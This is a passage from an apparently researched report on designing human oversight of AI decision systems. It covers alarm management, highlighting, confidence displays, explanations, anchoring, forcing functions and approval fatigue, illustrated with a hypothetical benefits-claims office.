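|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Date of payroll data | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.7 | −0.13 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Queue counter | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The scores can fall outside 0 to 1, so they are useful for ranking areas but aren't probabilities. In layout A, the clerk will often look at the counter and hardly ever at the date, although the date matters more for the decision. Layout B reverses where the clerk looks. Making an old date flash would add 4 to its score and put it first in either layout, but the basic formula doesn't account for whether someone looking 63 degrees away would see the flash.

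The weights are the weakest part of the comparison. Grundgeiger and colleagues cite studies in which adding effort to the model did not improve predictions for experts. If effort has no weight, the two layouts get identical scores, so the swap may help new clerks more than experienced ones. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) suggests using such models to narrow the range of layouts. The office would then try the best two or three with real clerks.

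### Overviews, grouping and colour

An overview display puts the state of the whole process on one screen, so operators don't have to open several pages to notice a problem. Operators at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which exploded in 2005, lacked a clear view because displays overlapped and obscured some critical alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). An overview can also reveal problems that no single case shows. If a faulty feed doubles everyone's recorded income, each refusal may look reasonable, but a chart of refusals per hour will show a jump.

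Grouping puts information that people need to compare close together. A clerk can compare declared income with the payroll figure at a glance if one is directly above the other, but has to remember one of them when switching between tabs. Designers call this the proximity compatibility principle. It also means that information for different tasks should not share the same space.

Colour attracts the eye only when the surroundings lack it. Many control-room designers therefore draw normal equipment in grey and reserve bright colours for abnormal states. If the claims system shows all 200 of the day's refusals in red, the clerk cannot tell from the colour which ones are doubtful. Showing only the few refusals with contradictory records in red would be more useful. Designers should also add a symbol or a word, since some operators are colour-blind.

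### Highlighting and its costs

Highlighting makes selected items more noticeable, and which items are highlighted matters more than how many. In an experiment by Frame and colleagues on military images, one tool highlighted every person and vehicle, while another highlighted only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential items better with the second tool, even though it marked fewer things. AI can make such selections automatically. *Design Principles for AI-Assisted Attention Aware Systems* (Nicosia and Kristensson, 2021) describes systems that search a scene for targets and make them more visible to the operator, for example in air traffic control.

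The main drawback of highlighting is that people may miss problems the software hasn't marked, as prescribers did when their warning software gave no warning. Suppose a clerk without highlighting catches 10 of the day's 20 wrong recommendations. With highlighting, the clerk catches 75% of marked errors but only 10% of unmarked ones. If the software marks 16 of the 20, the clerk catches about 12, more than without highlighting. If it marks only 10, the clerk catches 8 or 9, which is fewer. With these invented figures, the software must mark at least 62% of errors for highlighting to help.

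Even when the clerk catches more errors in total, they now catch hardly any of the four unmarked ones, compared with two before. An office should therefore measure the catch rates for marked and unmarked errors separately. A combined rate would hide a serious loss if the software tends to leave the most harmful errors unmarked.

Attention can also narrow to a compelling part of the display. One cockpit display shows the planned route as a tunnel in the sky that the pilot flies through. The tunnel makes steering easier, but Wickens and colleagues found that pilots using it missed 55% of very surprising events outside the aircraft, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Some of this gap may come from differences between the studies they combined, but SEEV could also explain it, because the tunnel changes constantly, which gives it high expectancy, and matters for the main task, which gives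 it high value. An AI agent's scrolling commentary could have the same effect on someone who is supposed to be checking its results.

### What deserves an alarm

An alarm interrupts the operator, so it needs a stronger justification than a highlight does. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper on the American standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By that definition, a "backup complete" message isn't an alarm, and neither is a message about a fault the operator can do nothing about.

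Designers set an alarm's priority by how severe the consequences would be and how soon the operator must respond. Severity alone is not enough, because a serious problem that can wait until tomorrow shouldn't distract the operator from one that can't. The claims office might use this scheme:

| If nobody responds | Minutes to respond | Hours to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of people get wrong refusals | High: income feed is faulty | Medium: tomorrow's feed has not arrived |
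| One person gets a wrong refusal | Medium: new payslip, letter about to go out | Low: new payslip, letter goes out tonight |
| A claim takes slightly longer | Low: clerk's session is about to expire | No alarm: add the claim to a work list |

Alarm priorities help only if operators can tell them apart. Amazu and colleagues tested this with 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. One group saw every alarm in white, and the other three saw low, medium and high priorities in yellow, orange and red. In the first scenario, people with white alarms rated the support they got from prioritisation at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.4 in the other groups. The difference is unsurprising because the first group had no prioritisation to rate. All groups rated the alarm list itself similarly. Most participants were engineering students, and the researchers left the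 effect on performance for a later analysis, so the experiment doesn't yet show that coloured priorities improve decisions.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process plants have the most developed rules on alarm rates. The main references are ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their benchmarks:

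| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, per operator console | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Split between priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from this |

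The EEMUA figures come from the guide's third edition, so plants should check them against the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Under the first target, the operator has about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. That means about 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift, two or three of them high priority. The 114 flags a day in the claims office average 2.4 every ten minutes, which would count as poor in a refinery. The comparison is rough, because the benchmarks are for large plants with central control rooms, and IChemE advises other industries to adjust them. Most of the office's flags can also wait an hour, so they belong in a work list, where they don't interrupt anyone.

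An average alarm rate can be misleading. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives an example of a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just below the limit of 18 at which it would have to act. A timeline of the same data shows long periods of unacceptable performance. In an extreme case, an operator could get 40 alarms in 20 minutes and eight in the rest of the shift and still meet the target average.

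A burst like this is an alarm flood, which starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. Floods often have a single cause. If a pump stops, the operator may get alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature within seconds. According to IChemE, operators in this position are likely to abandon the alarms and look for the cause another way. In 2018 a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and killed five workers. The consultancy exida reports that the US Chemical Safety Board listed weaknesses in alarm management among the contributing factors, including the lack of alarms that adapt to the state of the operation.

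Plants reduce alarm floods through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm and records why it exists and how important it is. A first step that takes less work is to fix the few alarms that go off most often for no good reason. Some of these "chatter", switching on and off as a measurement hovers around its limit. Engineers can stop this with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the measurement has moved clearly back to normal. They can also turn off the low-flow alarm while a pump is deliberately stopped, and give the alarm for a problem's cause a higher priority than the alarms for its effects.

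The same ideas apply to AI systems. If the income feed fails and 300 refusals become doubtful, the clerk should get one alarm about the feed, with the 300 claims grouped under it. But having few alarms doesn't by itself make an alarm system good. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also asks plants to check whether their high-priority alarms help operators understand the situation.

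### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

As with the claims office's flags, a low base rate makes most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 cases (1%) are real problems, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly goes off in 5% of normal cases raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are real. It is therefore normal for an operator to check five false alarms in a row, even though the supplier could fairly call the detector 95% accurate.

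Operators may then respond more slowly or stop responding. IChemE warns that people learn to ignore alarms that come too often, although its guidance gives no experimental data. Amazu and colleagues note that investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found that false alarms and false readings were common there. If operators answer a random half of the alarms, they respond to only about 48 of the 100 real problems, and the detector's 95% detection rate is no longer a useful guide to how safe the process is.

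Ignoring such alarms is usually a mistake. In the earlier example of a benefit where each error costs 5,000 euros and clerks catch 60% of errors, checking an alarm with a 16% chance of being real costs 20 euros and avoids an average loss of about 480 euros. Clerks see only that most checks find nothing, so the interface could show them how many real errors the alarms helped them catch last month.

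Designers can also make the alarms more reliable. In this example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% would produce equal numbers of real and false alarms. Designers could instead have the alarm sound only when a second detector of the same quality also flags the case. If the two detectors' errors are independent, they would raise about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones in every 10,000 cases, so 78% would be real, but they would miss about five more problems than one detector alone. The gain will be smaller in practice, because two detectors that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

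### Cues that depend on where the operator looks

An ordinary alarm goes off even if the operator has already seen the problem. With an eye tracker, a display can give a cue only when the operator has not looked. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student used several large screens to command three simulated drones protecting a convoy. The system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink only if the student did not look at an important change within three seconds.

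Each student did one trial with cues and one without, and was called away twice in each. The researchers scored performance out of 100, based on the convoy's remaining health (50%), completion time (35%) and reports of late air strikes (15%). Scores were significantly higher with cues (*p* = 0.013), but this difference appeared only among students who did the uncued trial first.

Practice could explain this pattern even if the cues help. Suppose cues add five points and a first round of practice also adds five. Students who do the uncued trial first then gain ten points in the second trial, five from the cues and five from practice. Students who start with cues lose five points when the cues disappear and gain five from practice, so their score doesn't change. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task. The researchers recommend a new study in which each person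 does only one version.

The gaze data doesn't establish how the cues worked. Students looked at the convoy's health gauge for a median of 13 seconds when they had cues and 19 seconds when they didn't. The researchers suggest that the convoy was in better condition with cues, so students had less reason to check it. In that case, better performance would have caused the change in gaze, rather than the reverse. Only two of the 16 gaze comparisons were significant, both for this gauge. With cues, students spent no more time, and if anything less, looking at the area where the messages appeared.

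The cues also did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, but for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. In interviews, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. This could mean that the cues worked without annoying anyone, or that something else raised the scores.

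### Guidance and movement as competitors for attention

Advice on a screen also takes attention away from what the advice is about. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 people searched a simulated building for victims. In two of three trials, they could press a key to get directions from a large language model in a chat panel and see the victims' health for five seconds. With this help, they rescued more victims per step and scored more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total.

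Participants also looked less at the building and more at the chat. The researchers divided them into "experts" and "novices" using tests of visual search and of tracking moving objects, so "expert" here refers to visual attention, not rescue experience. The drop in time looking at the building was about 60% smaller among experts. The researchers conclude that experts kept checking the advice against the scene. This is plausible, but the study didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the extra looking would have caught a mistake. It also can't separate the benefit of the directions from the benefit of seeing the victims' health.

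Movement attracts attention too. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) had 12 people without relevant experience watch eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views of each. The researchers calculated an attraction score for each activity by dividing its share of gaze shifts to a robot by its share of the time. An activity that took up 10% of the time but drew 20% of the shifts would score 2. Precise work with a robot's gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing still scored below 1.

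People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but agreement across scenes was much lower. Participants had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. Because nobody had to intervene, the study doesn't show whether they were looking at the right things.

The low score for standing still matters most for design. A robot that isn't moving may have finished its task, or it may be stuck and need help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot got stuck. The same can happen when an AI agent silently stops making progress. An interface can compensate by showing how long it has been since anything changed.

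### Whether better looking leads to better decisions

People can look straight at something and still miss it. A head-up display projects flight data onto the pilot's forward view, so the pilot doesn't have to look down. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues combined, pilots missed 36% of outside events with a head-up display and 27% without one, even though not having to look down should make those events easier to notice.

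Grundgeiger and colleagues tested the link between looking and awareness more directly by tracking the eyes of 61 anaesthesiologists as they put a simulated patient to sleep and inserted a breathing tube. The EV model predicted their gaze well over the whole procedure (correlation 0.78). But doctors who followed the model's "optimal" pattern more closely while inserting the tube were only slightly better at noticing relevant changes (correlation 0.26). The 16 doctors whom an expert judged to understand the patient's overall condition had not followed the pattern significantly more closely than the other 45.

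While the doctors inserted the tube, the patient's heart rate fell suddenly from 74 to 51 beats a minute. Only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed. They spent more than 90% of the time looking at the patient, as the task required, and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. Looking away at a monitor could have made the insertion more dangerous. The researchers suggest making such information more salient or having other staff help. If a colleague called out the heart rate, the doctor could keep watching the patient. The findings are limited because the researchers questioned each doctor only once and some doctors may have relied on the sound of the monitor.

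Guiding the eye helps when operators fail to look. Suppose the claims office's payroll data is out of date. A clerk looks at the date 40% of the time, notices that it is old in 70% of those cases, realises in half of these that the refusal may be wrong, and then stops the refusal 90% of the time. Clerks would therefore catch about 13% of these errors. A good highlight might raise looking to 100% and noticing to 95%, which would raise the catch rate to 43%. Making the date flash faster would add almost nothing, because half of the clerks who notice it still don't see why it matters. If a short explanation beside the date raised the share who do from 50% to 90%, the catch rate would reach 77%.

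Few studies measure the whole chain from display to decision. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 recent papers on AI decision support in detail and found that only 11 involved users in the evaluation. A useful test of a highlight or alarm would show operators the same wrong recommendations with and without it, include some errors that the software fails to mark, and count how many wrong recommendations the operators stop.

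## What the operator is shown and asked at a decision point

Even when the clerk is looking at the right claim, the decision depends on what else the screen shows, in what order, and what it asks. Most AI decision tools show the system's answer, sometimes with a confidence figure or reasons, and ask the person to accept or reject it. On average, this arrangement fails to use some of what the person and the system can each do alone.

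### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of the two alone.

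| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be chance, since there were only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was significant. The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered even more. In one study, an AI system was right 73% of the time on two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. With bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

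The loss does not appear to be limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but it returned in a larger analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) and fell short of the better of the two (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the agents may have misread some papers.

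These averages show that adding a person to a good system can make its decisions worse. They don't show that an office should remove its clerks, because the law may require an official to decide, and average accuracy counts a wrongly refused claim the same as a wrongly paid one. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence or its reasons made no significant difference on average, and the individual experiments help explain why.

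### Showing the AI's confidence

Using a confidence figure to point the clerk to doubtful claims helps only if the clerk can do better on them than the system, for example by telephoning the claimant. The same is true of referral. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

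Vague warnings can do harm. The same review describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people had observed affected acceptance more than the system's stated confidence. A clerk who has just seen 50 correct recommendations may therefore give little weight to a low confidence figure on the next one.

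An AI's high confidence can also make operators more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty did not change these ratings.

An office can also apply a rule to the confidence figure instead of relying on the clerk to interpret it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw the AI's probability for every option got 60.5% right. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and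 kept the person's answer otherwise. But when the AI was wrong, the final answer would have been right 31.2% of the time, down from 37.5%, because the rule would have accepted some confident errors. An office that cares mostly about rare, serious errors might reasonably reject such a rule.

### Reasons that help and reasons that persuade

Researchers disagree about whether explanations improve oversight. Supporters expect operators to inspect the AI's reasons and reject answers that rest on bad ones. Sceptics think operators rarely look that closely and take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people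 more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a well-known explanation for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an AI's explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. A wrong route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

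The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. Paying 50 cents for each maze answered correctly, rather than one cent, also reduced over-reliance.

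A clerk with 29 seconds per claim will probably skip a five-minute check but may do one that takes ten seconds. The explanation "Income above the limit" leaves the clerk to do the whole check, whereas "The March payslip shows 2,140 euros and the limit is 1,900" takes seconds to confirm if the payslip is open beside it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides some support for this kind of specific explanation. In a question-answering task, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

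Mazes are a favourable case, however, because each wrong route contains a visible mistake. When a claim is wrongly refused, the stated reasons may all be true. The payslip can be genuine and the arithmetic correct, but the claimant may have lost the job in April. A quick check of those reasons would then confirm the wrong answer.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. But on logic questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw an AI-written explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They accepted more of the AI's right answers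 (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), probably because readers can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Designers can also show reasons against the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The table shows acceptance rates derived from the published accuracy figures.

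| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With two-sided arguments, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that only the two-sided format truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each format had 25 participants, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a six-percentage-point difference from the group with no explanation could easily be chance. Showing the full reasoning also gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments (60.4%).

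Part of the dispute comes from what researchers measure. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. That is compatible with the sceptics' view, since people will also score higher if they simply follow a system that outperforms them more often. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes testing more directly whether a justification helps people judge if a particular answer is correct. The claims office could do this by giving clerks the same right and wrong recommendations with and without reasons. If clerks accept more of both when given reasons, the reasons are persuading them without helping them catch errors.

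### Showing separate evidence

A system that uses several kinds of evidence can show what each one suggests. The claims system might display one assessment based on payslips and another based on bank statements, so that the clerk is alerted when they conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars.

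Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. They saw photographs, specifications and the AI's overall verdict based on both. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Half of each group got written explanations, which made four groups of 60. Three car experts set the right answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the AI was right.

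| Separate verdicts | Right advice followed, hidden → shown | Wrong advice rejected, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

People treated agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points when they agreed, because the AI was right more often than wrong. If the same changes occurred in the claims office, where the system is right 98% of the time, the catch rate would fall by a third, but a manager who looked only at accuracy would see a rise of almost nine points and consider the new screen a success.

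Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant. Explanations raised it by a significant 2.9 points, but they did not help people reject wrong advice either. Even the group with both features got 66.9% right, less than the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

Disagreement might be more useful in a real system, where it may predict errors. Participants also got no feedback to help them learn what disagreement meant. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people how reliable the system is then. For example, a clerk might read "payslips and bank statements disagree; one in eight such recommendations is wrong". Nobody has tested that design. Designers should avoid presenting two outputs of one model as independent opinions.

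### Asking for the operator's judgment first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it, an effect called anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately with radiologists who first made a provisional diagnosis. The first group agreed with the AI more, even when it was wrong, and rated it as more useful. The second group was more likely to disregard the AI's advice, possibly because they had to reopen a diagnosis they had just finished. Asking operators to judge first can therefore replace some over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance.

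Asking operators for their own estimate first doesn't remove the AI's influence. Researchers measure this influence by how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If a clerk estimates an income at 1,000 euros, sees the system's estimate of 1,400 and settles on 1,200, the share is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved 0.51 of the way on average, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible when both estimates are equally good, so this figure alone doesn't show how much of the movement was a mistake.

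The order of the evidence matters as well as the order of the verdicts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to assess four products using customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The AI summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. People said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Opinions about products have no right answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. Still, it gives the office a reason to show the payslips before a summary that reads "probable fraud".

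An early answer from the AI also discourages people from admitting they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment on 35% of questions without AI advice and on 1% with it. When money depended on the answer, the figure with advice rose to only 7%. A clerk's first screen should therefore include an option such as "need more evidence", which is often the right decision for an incomplete claim.

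Independent judgment takes more time because the clerk has to do the whole task before the system helps. The office could ask for it only on refusals, or ask one factual question first, such as which of two income figures is current. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked similarly, reading each scan before switching on the software's marks.

### Making the operator wait, question or justify

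Designers can interrupt a quick decision to make people think. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and clinicians used them, for example as checklists, before designers added them to AI tools. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential experiment that tested them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

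Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. Others were forced to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people in the forced groups chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

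Across all questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), because people also followed the AI less when it was right. On a stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited significantly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they caught fewer errors. An office that chooses the interface its clerks like best could therefore easily choose a worse one.

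Later researchers looked for questions that slow people down and also make them think about the content. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants found it more helpful. Asking both questions did not help further.

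Requiring a written reason had a more selective effect. For *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four contained planted flaws: an invented theory with false references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. The researchers assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to also give a brief written reason for each decision. One student in the second group did not finish.

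Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but this difference was not significant. This is a better result than the forcing functions achieved with the meals, because students rejected more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones.

The reasons were often shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase several times. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was false or doubtful. More often, students said it did not fit their argument, so they might have accepted a false theory that suited them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effects of spending longer on the decision and of the hint that something might be wrong.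 Half the suggestions were flawed, compared with 2% in the claims office, where clerks might soon settle on a stock phrase.

Among students who didn't accept every recommendation, those who wrote reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight decisions, or 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, written reasons would take a clerk an extra 73 minutes a day for 200 refusals, or six hours for all 1,000 recommendations. The office should therefore require written reasons only for decisions where an error does serious harm, and ask for something specific, such as the document that supports the refusal.

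### Setting the default and the question

The default is what happens when the clerk presses Enter or accepts whatever the screen has already selected. It matters most for decisions the clerk barely considers. Suppose a clerk presses Enter on 60 of the day's 200 refusals without reading them. At a 2% error rate, about 1.2 of these are wrong. If Enter sends the letter, the harm is about 960 euros a day, using the earlier figure of 800 euros for each wrong refusal. If Enter holds the letter until the next day, about 59 correct refusals go out a day late. Holding is the better default if each delay costs less than about 16 euros and someone reads the held cases the next day.

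The office could also select nothing in advance and make accepting and rejecting equally easy. That removes an obvious bias, but it may not make clerks think. Tao and colleagues gave a third group of students a single choice to accept all the suggestions, reject all or accept some. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, so extra clicks alone seem to achieve little. None of these experiments varied which button was already selected, so the case for a particular default rests mainly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

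A larger change is to stop asking the clerk to make the same decision as the system. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone (0.22), but with so few results the gain could be chance. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

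In the claims office, the software could compare the dates and figures while the clerk finds out what the documents don't show. The screen would show the question "Does the claimant still have this job?" instead of "Approve this refusal?" The clerk can't answer that by agreeing with the system, and may have to telephone the claimant.

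## How repeated approval requests weaken review

A clerk who has already answered 200 similar questions that day will answer even a good one poorly. This approval fatigue has become a practical problem with AI agents, which may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users mostly want to get on with their own task, yet must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. According to Bengio and colleagues, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government consulted companies about agents.

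### Why people catch less when they are asked more

Several effects weaken review, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The oldest known is that people detect less the longer they watch, which is why Bainbridge thought operators could monitor a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that reviewing records afterwards doesn't avoid the problem, because that work is more eventful but also more repetitive, so attention still suffers.

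People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They stop looking sooner, because most searches find nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they object. A standard model of detection shows how much the demand for evidence can matter. Suppose each claim gives the clerk an impression of how suspicious it is, as a number. For right recommendations the numbers follow a bell curve around 0, and for wrong ones a bell curve around *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. If *b* is the base rate of errors, a clerk who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object above

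*d*/2 + ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d*.

With *d* = 2 and half the recommendations wrong, the cut-off is 1 and the clerk catches 84% of errors. If only 2% are wrong, the cut-off rises to 2.95 and the clerk catches 17% of errors, although the clerk is just as good at telling right from wrong. A clerk who considers a missed error 49 times as bad as a false alarm would return to a cut-off of 1 and catch 84% of errors, but would also overturn about 155 correct recommendations a day.

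The third effect is habit. Approving a harmless request lets the work continue, while refusing one stops it with no visible benefit. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who has answered 200 has an 82% chance of never having seen a dangerous one, so they are likely to conclude from experience that reading requests is a waste of time. A break may restore attention, but dangerous requests remain just as rare and the habit persists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the decline in review can be well advanced before any failure reveals it.

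### When more requests give less protection

In the earlier example, the riskiest 100 claims contained 15 of the day's 20 errors. A clerk who reviews only those claims and catches 60% of their errors stops nine. A clerk who reviews all 1,000 claims must catch more than 45% of the errors to stop more than nine.

The referral arithmetic left this cost out, because it treated the catch rate as fixed. Suppose the cases already referred contain *D* errors, the clerk catches a share *c* of them, and every further request lowers that share by *δ*. Referring one more case with error risk *p* then gains *pc* and loses about *δD*, so it helps only if

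*p* > *δD*/*c*.

If the clerk's queue contains 15 errors, the clerk catches 60% of them, and each added request lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points, then a claim is worth adding only if its risk of error is at least 2.5%. The average claim has a 2% risk, so adding it would do more harm than good, even if the clerk's time were free.

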